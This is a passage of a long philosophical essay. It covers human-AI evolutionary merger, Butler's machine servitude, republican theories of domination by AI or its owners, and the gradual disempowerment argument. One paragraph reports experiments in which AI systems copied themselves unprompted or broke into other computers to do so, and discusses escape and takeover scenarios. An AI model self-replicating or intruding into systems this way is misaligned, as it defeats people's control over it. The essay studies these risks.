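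### Three routes

In a 2025 opinion article, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg described a different possibility. They imagined AI as one system spread across the world, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). People might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. They saw early signs of this in AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partner, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). They suggested that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

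All of this could happen without the whole reproducing. If there is only one AI system, a child's birth adds a person to the whole, much as cell division adds a cell to a body, without creating a second whole.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls a transition autogenic if one partner originates within the other's lineage, as AI does because people make it. Contagious cancers are a partial parallel. One that affects dogs began as a dog's own cells and now spreads from dog to dog as a separate lineage, though it still harms them. Rainey thinks the category is worth naming because people may still regard something they made as a mere tool after it has become part of how they reproduce. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that he does not predict this will happen with AI, but he distinguishes three routes by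 which it might.

On one route, AI persists without reproducing. Its makers retrain and update it, so it keeps the improvements it acquires, and it influences which people do well. This could affect human evolution, as dairy farming did by favouring people who could digest milk as adults, but farmers and cows did not become one individual. Rainey allows that a society could come closer by letting people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, but he concludes that such arrangements remain largely outside full evolutionary individuality unless people and AI reproduce as a whole. The AI that he and Hochberg described in 2025 therefore does not meet that standard by itself, and he now treats it as a scaffold that might help selection to act on people and AI together.

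Rainey says today's language models broadly fit this route, and the criterion supports him. Companies serve the same few models to hundreds of millions of people, so a mother's chatbot and her daughter's are hardly more alike than two strangers' chatbots. A chatbot's records of its user do vary, but children do not ordinarily inherit them.

Another route to a merger requires AI systems that copy themselves with variations, forming lineages of their own. The descendants of each partner would also have to stay with the descendants of the other, so that the pair reproduces as a unit. People and dogs have lived together for more than 10,000 years without meeting this condition, because a family's descendants and its dog's descendants need not stay together. Rainey also expects the partners' interests to conflict, so the partnership would need some way to punish cheats or choose better partners.

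Researchers disagree about how near such lineages are. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that the breeding methods used in AI development are domestication, because people set the tests and decide what gets copied. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They grant that this is not yet a result of evolution, but the experiments do show that human control over copying can fail. Even so, an AI that escaped and multiplied would reproduce independently of people, as rats do, unless particular copies stayed with particular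 people and their children, as mitochondria do.

In the remaining route, which Rainey proposed in 2023, children inherit AI derived from their parents' systems. He considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. AI lineages and inherited AI could both give the human-AI unit parents and offspring of its own, which persistent AI cannot.

Rainey's most plausible example is a business. Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce. Suppose a chain of dental practices put its routines, training and decision-making into an AI system that anyone could install in a new town, where it would recruit new dentists. Practices that copied themselves well would become more common, and Rainey expects these practices would keep and promote staff based on how well they complied with the system.

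This probably wouldn't be a merger of people and AI. The practice passes on its system and routines, but the new practice hires strangers rather than the dentists' children. The dentists have children or not, as they would have done anyway. They are closer to something the business needs from its surroundings, as a plant needs soil, and that might be a worse position than being part of the whole.

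### Too loose or too slow

Other biologists and philosophers doubt that anything cultural passes from parent to offspring faithfully enough for selection to build a new individual. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, uses this argument against claims that human societies are evolutionary individuals. The paper draws on Daniel McShea, who distinguishes three ways selection can favour something: it may persist longer, grow larger or leave more offspring. Only leaving more offspring reliably produces complex adaptations, and societies mostly just persist or spread. The paper also draws on Kim Sterelny, who points out that people learn from many members of their community, so a custom usually has no clear parent.

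Rainey accepts the criticism as it applies to societies, so it does not directly refute his proposal about parents and children. A computer can also copy a file much more exactly than a child learns a custom. But the child would also have to keep the same copy. Rainey says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as a unit if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and acquired no others later. Inherited AI would fail the same test whenever a company updated the software or a teenager chose the assistant her friends used instead.

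The distinction between growth and reproduction matters for businesses too. Sterelny remarks that a large tree is not fitter for having more cells. If head office updates the AI system in all thousand branches of a chain at once, the chain has grown like the tree. It has reproduced only if the branches keep their own versions of the system and open new branches that inherit them.

Loose inheritance weakens selection without abolishing it. Breeders estimate how far selection changes a trait in one generation with the equation

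R = h²S

S is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by number of offspring, and the average of their whole generation. R is the difference between the offspring's average and that same generation's average, and h² is the fraction of S that the offspring inherit. Suppose those who become parents use AI for ten hours a week more than average. If their children inherit the whole difference, average use rises by ten hours in a generation, or about 28 years. If they inherit a tenth of it, average use rises by only one hour, and a company could cause a larger change in a week by redesigning its app.

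So selection needs more time when inheritance is looser, and human generations are long. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take almost a thousand years. Genetic change might take far longer. *Pan-Evo* suggests that if AI took over some of the brain's work, selection might favour smaller brains, which use less energy and make birth safer. But it adds that the gene variants involved are usually rare and recessive, so a substantial change could take thousands of generations, or more than 50,000 years.

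AI could change much faster than that. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where a co-author of *Evolvable AI* works, notes that evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. A partnership between people and AI might therefore change greatly within a lifetime while human genes stayed the same. But most of that change would come from learning and design, and very little from selection among families. Businesses could copy themselves in days, so the objection about time does not apply to them, but their staff would change through hiring and training.

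Together, the two objections make it unlikely that families and inherited AI will become a new kind of individual within any period people now plan for. They do not settle whether AI lineages will evolve by themselves.

### The position of the mitochondrion

If people and AI merged, Rainey expects that people would lose autonomy, because the parts have lost it in every known transition. He also warns that the partner that starts a merger may not control the result. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. People might likewise become an essential but subordinate part of the whole, even though they invented AI.

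The example supports only half of the warning. It shows that partners can end up very unequal, but nobody knows which microbe started the merger. If the archaeon started it by swallowing the bacterium, it also ended up in control. Control is also partly shared, since many of the bacterium's genes moved into the nucleus and still work there.

Mitochondria show how a close symbiosis can include subordination. They and the nucleus cannot live without each other, and their interests mostly coincide because they depend on the same cell to reproduce. But they can share interests without sharing control, just as the captain and rowers of a galley will all drown if it sinks, though the captain decides where it goes. If people and AI merged, selection would favour traits that helped the whole leave more descendants, and obedience in people might be one of them.

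*Cognition spaces* (2026) warns that people may lose autonomy if they integrate deeply with AI without a way to control conflict between the parts. On Rainey's account, controlling that conflict successfully could also take away their autonomy. A body, for example, controls conflict among its cells largely by preventing them from dividing when division would benefit them individually, and a cell that escapes this control may become cancerous.

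Hochberg is less worried. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes him as saying that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life even though the parts lost their autonomy. But those are advantages of the whole, and they would comfort people only if they cared more about the whole than about running their own lives.

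People might mind becoming part of a larger evolving unit, as a mitochondrion presumably does not, because they could join one without merging their minds with anything. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that evolutionary and cognitive unity can each exist without the other. Selection may act on a group that has no single mind, and a person and a machine may form one thinking system without reproducing as a unit, as Otto and his notebook would if Clark and Chalmers are right. Shi finds that AI already supports people's thinking in many settings, but that nobody has shown a person and an AI system sharing one lasting, revisable understanding of events. People could therefore belong to a larger evolving unit and still have wishes of their own, and selection on that unit might not favour respecting those wishes.

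## The case that people become subject to their machines

People could lose control of their lives to machines without merging with them. Butler argued that this had already begun in a letter of June 1863, which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed as "Darwin Among the Machines". He traced all machinery back to the lever and compared its history to the evolution of animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. In his view, machines therefore improve by serving people, who put more and more labour into feeding, repairing and perfecting them. Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He thought any objection that this was impossible would only prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

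In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter of *Erewhon* that opens his treatise, the writer says he fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that yet exists. They have come so far in a thousand years, and the world may last another twenty million. In *The Machines*, he argues that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", in answer to the objection that machines must always remain our inferiors because people scrap any that stop being useful. He thinks people left with no tools, no clothes and no knowledge of how to make them would be extinct in six weeks. He compares stokers to cooks for their engines, and counts the miners, merchants and ships that bring the coal, concluding that perhaps more people are looking after machines than after other people. He adds that machines cannot compete with one another, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects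 to replace an old machine with a better one falls behind his rivals.

Butler did not believe all of this. Writing to Charles Darwin in 1872, Butler, in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, called it an "obviously absurd theory" that machines were about to supplant the human race, and said he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He wanted to show how plausible a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition, and his hidden target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*. But the argument about servitude does not need machines to become a higher form of life, and it may be sound even if its inventor was joking. Without the jokes, it goes like this:

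1. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best.
2. They therefore come to need machines that they could once have done without.
3. They must then spend their lives tending these machines, because the machines will not run otherwise and because rivals who tend theirs will win.
4. People who must spend their lives tending something they cannot give up are its slaves.

The first two steps are plausible, and the third is true of many people. The fourth is weak, because people can depend on something and tend it without serving it. Most of mankind would starve without wheat, rice and maize, and farmers have weeded and watered such plants for ten thousand years. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Sapiens* (2011) that wheat domesticated people, but a farmer weeds his wheat because he wants the harvest. If another crop paid better, he would plough the wheat under, and the wheat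 could not stop him. We serve someone when we act for their purposes, and wheat has no purposes that we could act for.

Butler's own comparison of people with horses and dogs also weakens his argument. He pointed out that if every animal in Britain except man died, and foreign trade stopped, a fearful number of people would die too. The British depended on their livestock but still ruled it, so we can't tell who is the master from who depends on whom.

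Although his letter calls for war on the machines, Butler meant the comparison with livestock to be reassuring. He argued that the machines would need people to build them, feed them and turn their remains into new machines, so "our interests are inseparable from theirs". He expected them to treat us kindly, as he believed we treat cattle and sheep, and thought we would probably be better off tame than wild. The treatment of chickens on modern farms makes the comparison less reassuring.

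Crops can nevertheless be used to enslave people. In the Book of Genesis, famine strikes Egypt while Pharaoh's granaries are full. The Egyptians give him their money for grain, then their livestock, and finally their land and themselves. They depend on grain, but Pharaoh becomes their master because he can refuse to sell it. Dependence leads to servitude when somebody can exploit it. If people are becoming subject to AI, that somebody might be the AI itself or its owners. Some writers think it is neither, and that everyone now has to obey a technical order that nobody directs.

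### The slave with a kind master

A Roman slave with an indulgent master might come and go as he liked for years. The Romans still considered him unfree because he did everything only with his master's permission, as Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination*. Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, has built a theory of freedom on this idea. He calls the theory republican, after the Roman republic and its later admirers.

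On Pettit's account, someone interferes in a choice if they remove an option, replace it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate the choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could sack a worker for her political remarks but lets her speak freely at election time. Her latitude is not liberty, because her employer ultimately decides whether she may speak.

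Almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else in some small way, so Pettit limits the serious complaint to power over "basic liberties". These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. People are protected enough in these choices if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be perfect. The prospect of social disgrace sometimes restrains the powerful well enough, and trivial penalties may need no safeguard.

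Pettit also distinguishes depending on another's will from merely lacking self-sufficiency. Nobody is self-sufficient, so needing something does not by itself make a person unfree. Butler ignores this distinction in his fourth step. He shows that people cannot manage without machines, but not that people are subject to anyone's will. On the other hand, if machines did come to rule us, their kindness would, on Pettit's theory, be irrelevant to whether we were free.

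*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the theory to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it care about us. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", so a superintelligence that cared about us would still be our master.

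Sparrow thinks that people would not be free under a friendly AI, even if it always asked them what they wanted and then did it. A government that listens to its citizens still dominates them unless they can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and people who write about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. Sparrow allows that people might remain free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and points out that permanently fixed motives would be dangerous if its idea of our interests departed from our own.

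Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that by the same reasoning we should hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere in our choices at will and we could not depose him. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. If people became decadent and decided to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comforts, Luck argues, it would be better to have an AI that could overrule them. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children in order to care for them properly.

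These cases suggest that freedom is not the only thing worth having, but they help much less in deciding whether to build a superintelligence. Children grow up, and God, on the conception Luck uses, is perfectly good by definition. We would have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour before it had power over us, and if we were wrong we could not take the power back. Luck is also not confident that a superintelligence would be the right sort of ruler.

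### Whether a thing without a will can dominate

Sparrow and Luck discuss an AI that can want things. Existing systems may not want anything, and most republican theorists think that only an agent can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that bad weather and disease can ruin our plans but dominate us only metaphorically, because to complain of domination is to complain about other people. Pettit argues that a dominator must also be aware of its power, since someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere can't interfere at will.

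Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, conclude that automation could make people freer. They think officials have less power over citizens when a machine applies the rules. If the law lets a police officer search anyone he reasonably suspects, passers-by depend on his judgement, however well he means. When a camera issues tickets for running a red light, drivers don't depend on an officer's mood or have to be polite to him.

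One objection is that the machine only carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this in some cases. If a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, and its customers can neither contest the decisions nor influence the bankers, the bankers are still in charge. They think a public system could be different if the people's representatives chose it, citizens could challenge its decisions, and it used only factors that everyone could accept. Even a system that fell short of this might be an improvement, because officials would have to settle the rule in advance and could not invent a new one for a person they disliked.

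This argument applies better to a traffic camera than to a language model. Nobody writes down the rule by which a language model assesses an asylum claim, and it might treat two similar claims differently because of how the applicants worded them. That looks like discretion, although no official is exercising it. If the model has no will, the applicant is in something like the position of a farmer in a drought. But a ministry installed the model and could switch it off, so her complaint is against the ministry.

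If the model has something like a will, Sparks and Jayaram's argument no longer applies to it. They say so in a footnote, setting aside highly advanced AI as remote from their concerns. Such AI seems less remote now that AI agents pursue goals through long tasks, though pursuing a goal set by someone else may not amount to having a will. Their disagreement with Sparrow is therefore smaller than it looks. He gives no reason to fear a traffic camera, and they could agree with him that a machine with desires and enough power would be our master.

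Sparks and Jayaram also think people would lose something if machines applied the law. A convicted man can resent the judge, and the judge may feel his resentment. Nobody can sensibly resent a program, and its designer can often say that she did not foresee the case. They suggest being able to blame those who judge us may be part of living together as equals. So a program might free a man from the whims of officials but leave him with nobody to blame.

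Other philosophers deny that domination requires an agent. Sparks and Jayaram describe an example from Dorothea Gädeke, in which a mugger waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but the law would punish him effectively only if he attacked a man. Gädeke concludes that the society's own arrangements dominate women, even if no mugger ever turns up. By this standard, a benefits system that discounts the appeals of one class of claimant would dominate those claimants even if the system had no mind. Pettit's side can reply that such arrangements give power to the men who benefit from them, as a gun does to a robber, and that those men are the dominators.

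The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic wrong is inferiority to another person. As Pettit describes his view, only individual human beings can be inferior or superior to one another in this sense, and ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. On this view, a company's directors could be someone's social superiors, but a company or a program could not. Butler's prediction that we shall become "the inferior race" would then be about our abilities, and people can live with things much stronger and quicker than they are without ranking below them.

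### The owners

Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that a craftsman makes use of a tool, but in the factory the machine makes use of the worker. A handloom weaver starts when he likes and sets his own pace, whereas in a mill the engine sets the pace and the worker does whatever small task the machinery leaves him. His skill no longer matters much, because the machinery does the work that required it.

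Unlike Butler, Marx did not think that machines were the workers' masters. He argued that machinery in itself shortens and lightens work, but that it had the opposite effect in the mills because their owners used it to get more out of each worker. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish the machines from the way capitalists used them, and to stop smashing the machines.

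Some recent Marxists extend this argument to AI. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that inventors have long modelled machines on the way people divided up their work. Charles Babbage designed his calculating engine in the 1820s to take over arithmetic that teams of human calculators had broken into simple steps. AI companies similarly train their models on what people have written, drawn and recorded. If Pasquinelli is right, the instructions an AI system gives a worker come from the accumulated knowledge of other workers, which now belongs to a company.

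The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis writes about warehouses where software has replaced the human bosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the software assigns work and cuts the hours of workers who fail to meet its standards, or dismisses them. Workers typically cannot contest its decisions. The company is still the boss, because it chose the software, profits from it, and could replace it or overrule any dismissal, even if it never looks at the dismissals.

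American labour reformers of the nineteenth century argued that a worker who owns no land, tools or materials can resign from any particular job but still has to find another master to work for. The courier whose app sets her route and how long she has for each delivery is in this position if the only other jobs she can get come with a similar app.

People who are not employees may also be subject to the companies. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, finds domination in advertising and social media. He gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements for rings don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. The man changes his behaviour to avoid interference, but the penalty is probably too small to count by Pettit's standard. Hamilton is more convincing about elections. The companies can influence what voters see,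 and governments have difficulty holding to account a company that operates across many countries and changes its products faster than legislators can write rules.

*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) discusses AI in medicine, finance, the courts and government, where a bad decision can lead someone to lose their treatment and then their job. Many people want these decisions explained. Maas thinks explanations are necessary but not enough, because a dictator could explain exactly when and why he interferes with his subjects and still be a dictator. Inviting citizens to help design the systems would not be enough either if developers could ignore them. Maas therefore looks to laws that would let citizens force developers to take them into account.

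At present, AI's owners are the most plausible masters. They have wills of their own and know a good deal about their power, so they could use people's dependence deliberately, as Pharaoh did. How far they dominate anyone varies from place to place, depending on the courts, regulators and whether there is another supplier. Pettit's requirement that a dominator be aware of its power has an odd result. A company that had never noticed that its assistant could sway how its users vote would begin to dominate them in that respect as soon as it found out, although nothing had changed for the users.

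### An order that nobody directs

Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued in his 1872 essay *On Authority* that workers who took over a cotton mill would still be subject to its machinery, because everyone there would still have to start and stop with the steam engine. He called the machinery of a large factory much more despotic than the small capitalists had ever been, and he thought this was unavoidable in large-scale industry.

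The owners may not be free either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist William Clare Roberts finds in Marx an account of domination by the market. In this account, a manufacturer may have views about what is worth making, but he has to make what is most profitable or lose his business to someone who does. If he makes something better or cheaper, he only increases the pressure on everyone else.

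In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the sociologist Jacques Ellul went further and denied that capitalism was the root cause. His subject was "technique", meaning every rationally developed method for getting the most efficient result in any field, including filing systems, propaganda and athletic training as well as machinery. Technique grows through countless small improvements that nobody plans as a whole. Ellul also thought that it removes choice, because once people can measure which of two methods works better, whoever chooses between them is only recording a result. For example, a general who prefers cavalry to tanks will lose to one who uses tanks. *The Machines* contains much the same idea in its passage about people who fall behind because they neglect to improve their machines.

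People do sometimes refuse an efficient technique. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978, when it was ready to run, a narrow majority voted in a referendum not to open it, and it has never produced nuclear power. Ellul could reply that Austrians went on using as much electricity as before and imported some of it from countries with nuclear plants. Still, they made a kind of choice that, according to his theory, people no longer make. Efficiency also depends on the goal. A car is more efficient than a bicycle for reaching the office but less efficient for getting exercise. A commuter cannot work out which of these goals he should have by measuring efficiency.

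But technology can also affect what people want. Langdon Winner called this reverse adaptation, and in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described several ways large technical systems cause it. The people who run these systems try to control the markets they depend on and influence the agencies that regulate them. When a system has achieved its purpose, they look for a new one that suits its abilities. They also encourage the public to need what the system supplies. Suppose a police force buys software that predicts burglaries well and frauds badly. The force may send more officers after burglars, report the results with pride, and within a few years regard burglary as the crime that matters, even though nobody decided that fraud victims deserve less help.

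On Pettit's view there is no master in such a case, because people do not depend on anyone's will. If every law firm adopts AI because the others have, each firm is under pressure from the rest and adds to the pressure on them. This pressure can do serious harm even though nobody is giving orders. The people involved could end it by agreeing to stop, as a majority of Austrian voters did.

It therefore seems better not to call the technical order a master, even if it makes people serve ends they never chose. If there is no tyrant to remove, people would instead need to act together, for example through a law that binds all the firms at once. Winner suggested that they might also disconnect a technology for a time, as an experiment, to learn how much they depended on it and whether they still wanted what it provided. This is much milder than Butler's war on the machines, and it would test whether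 giving up a machine was as impossible as people assumed.

### The master who loses his skill

People might also suffer while they remained in charge. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel tells a story about a master and a servant. Two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him as independent. One fears death more than he wants recognition, so he gives in and becomes the other's servant. The victory doesn't satisfy the master, because the only recognition he gets comes from someone he does not respect. He also enjoys things without working on them. The servant has to hold back his own desires and shape things for his master's use, and he can see his own powers in what he has made. His work gives him a kind of independence that the master only seemed to have.

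*False Frankensteins*, an essay on computers, takes a practical point from Hegel: when a master orders a slave to do a task that requires dexterity or knowledge of a craft, the slave, not the master, acquires that skill or knowledge. Aristotle had already remarked that knowing how to give a slave orders was nothing very grand.

In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses Hegel to answer the old warning that robots will enslave us. He argues that the main problem is that we remain masters, but "vulnerable, alienated, and automated" ones. Owners of automatic machines depend on them and no longer deal directly with the things the machines work on. Coeckelbergh defines work as mixing one's labour with nature, so he does not count supervising such a machine as work. He does count repairing it, because it takes know-how. He also makes an exception for a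 surgeon who operates through a robot, because much of the action remains in her hands.

Coeckelbergh also questions describing people and technology as masters and slaves. He thinks this rests on doubtful assumptions about how people relate to technology, though it draws attention to power and unemployment among people. The comparison with Hegel's servant calls for caution too, because the servant gains something from his work by being conscious of himself and of what he has made. A program that drafts contracts may get better at drafting them without gaining any sense of independence. Hegel's servant also doesn't take over the household, and Hegel moves on to the Stoics, who held that a person could be free in thought whether on a throne or in chains.

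Losing a skill does not by itself turn a master into a servant. A Roman who could not cook still owned his cook, and he could judge the dinner by tasting it. But a lawyer who has forgotten how to draft a contract may not be able to tell whether the one her AI system has written is any good. She can reject it and the system will write another, but she will have no better grounds for accepting the second draft than the first.

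## The case that people are being displaced

Masters and servants need each other. Hegel's master eats because his servant works, and Pharaoh wanted the Egyptians' land and labour enough to trade grain for them. But a civilisation that has displaced its people can run without their work, and perhaps without their say in what it should do.

Horses were first subjugated and then displaced. For thousands of years people owned them and worked them hard, and a horse that went lame was a serious loss to its owner. As farmers bought tractors, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The number fell because few people wanted to breed animals they had no work for, not because anyone had turned against horses. The horses of 1960, many of them kept for riding, may well have had easier lives than their ancestors.

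A slave has some protection that those horses lost. He can work slowly or break his tools, and an owner who starves him loses the harvest. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Displaced people may have nobody giving them orders, but they lack this protection because nobody loses much if they go hungry.

### What being needed has done for people

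*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud, 2025) is the best-known version of this argument. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and fairly cooperative. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work and the thinking, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. This could happen even if no AI system ever sought power.

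Someone who buys a cup of coffee is paying many strangers to grow, ship and roast the beans, and she can do so because somebody pays her. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed at about 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated work. An AI that did nearly all mental work better than people would leave them little other work to move into. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would also stop training for work they expected machines to take, which would give employers another reason to buy machines.

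People might become richer than they are now, through dividends or a state income, but control a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, so that many could not afford necessities even during a boom.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need did much to make governments responsive to their subjects. Even a dictator depends on policemen who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI firms paid most of the tax and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

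Beliefs and customs have also needed people to survive, so a belief that ruins its holders tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and now number a handful. This limit might no longer hold once machines can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, these became training data, and models from other companies now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little damage, but it spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

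Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI firms to pay everybody an income could protect people from a bad economy only by making them dependent on the state. Citizens have had influence over the state because it relied on their taxes, and they would lose that influence while the state gained power over them through its payments. 80,000 Hours quotes Duvenaud as expecting many citizens to become full-time activists, since they could only get richer by persuading the government to give their group more. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which would make further automation harder to oppose.

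All this assumes that people lose influence when nobody needs them. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and needs little from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has given most citizens free schooling and health care, and many of them government jobs. But they have little say in how they are governed, which fits relative disempowerment quite well. Norway also has oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. But it also taxes its citizens heavily, so it has never stopped needing them. The proposed AI tax could create the same problem, because a government that lived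 on it would itself be a rentier state.

Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Most do no paid work, and governments could save a lot of money by abandoning them. Yet many governments hardly dare to trim pensions, because pensioners vote and younger people hope to grow old themselves. One could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and who would not tolerate seeing their parents starve. If so, we have no example of a whole population keeping its influence after nobody needed it, or of one losing its influence for that reason.

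### Owners and voters

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the argument one of the smarter ones of its kind, but questions whether people were ever in control. It argues that a lone individual has almost no power against a society united against him, with or without AI, but that societies seldom unite to exploit harmless individuals and AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people. This answers the fear of an AI conspiracy better than the fear of displacement, which can happen without collusion. Tractors displaced horses without any collusion among tractor makers, and competition between the makers only made tractors cheaper.

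The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that people differ from horses because people own the machines. If human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push these down to the cost of the computers they ran on, and governments could tax the rest. The likely result would be that a few people held immense power and a great many had none. A few dozen leaders of states and AI companies could presumably cooperate to keep their power, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were losing it. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its makers intend, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI does what its makers intend.

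This seems right, but it offers little comfort to anyone who doesn't own shares in an AI company. Most people would be out of work and without influence in either case.

Ownership may also be less secure than the reply assumes, since an owner's claim has value only while others enforce it. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that French peasants hated the nobles' privileges more because the nobles no longer governed the countryside. The nobles had kept their dues and exemptions after losing the work that once justified them, and they lost these privileges too in the Revolution. Owners who no longer understood what their companies did might be in a similar position.

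*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that politics can protect people, because they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but with politicians relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws mean. But voters have always relied on others to carry out their decisions, and human officials sometimes delay. How well voting protects people therefore depends largely on whom the AI systems in government obey. If those systems reliably obeyed the law, voters might get their way more often than they do now, whether or not anyone needed their labour.

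Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects as a sociologist that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise, perhaps well before machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think that those who resist will lose to those who do not. Their argument is less plausible once a law binds every firm in a country, though the country could still lose to foreign rivals.

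A temporary loss of influence would be much less serious than a permanent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Poland's neighbours divided it in 1795, and the Poles had no state of their own until 1918. They regained one partly because all three of the empires that ruled them collapsed. An automated state might not collapse in the same way, because it would not depend on an army of tired conscripts.

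### Is Licklider's interim ending?

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), co-written by two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that people will probably have to compete with other people who work with machines before they have to compete with machines working alone. If these teams of people and machines win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. Licklider also expected people to work in partnership with machines before machines became dominant, as has already happened in chess.

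In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both consulted computers. In 2005 an online tournament let people enter with any combination of players and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were good at getting their programs to examine a position deeply and at deciding which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that weak players with machines and a good method could beat a strong computer on its own, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

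Mixed teams had a clear advantage for perhaps 10 or 15 years. As programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a person to catch, and a player who overruled the machine was increasingly likely to be wrong. In correspondence chess, players may use computers and have days to think about each move, and at the top level almost every game is now a draw. That does not quite prove that the people contribute nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a brilliant human partner would have no way to show it. But who operates the computers hardly seems to matter now, although it mattered a great deal in 2005.

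Huge numbers of people still play chess, and they would rather watch the best human players than the much stronger programs. Chess has survived because people enjoy playing and watching it, and nobody ever needed the players to find good moves. Most work, however, is done because someone needs the result. A patient who needs a tumour removed is unlikely to pay extra for a less reliable surgeon because the surgeon is human.

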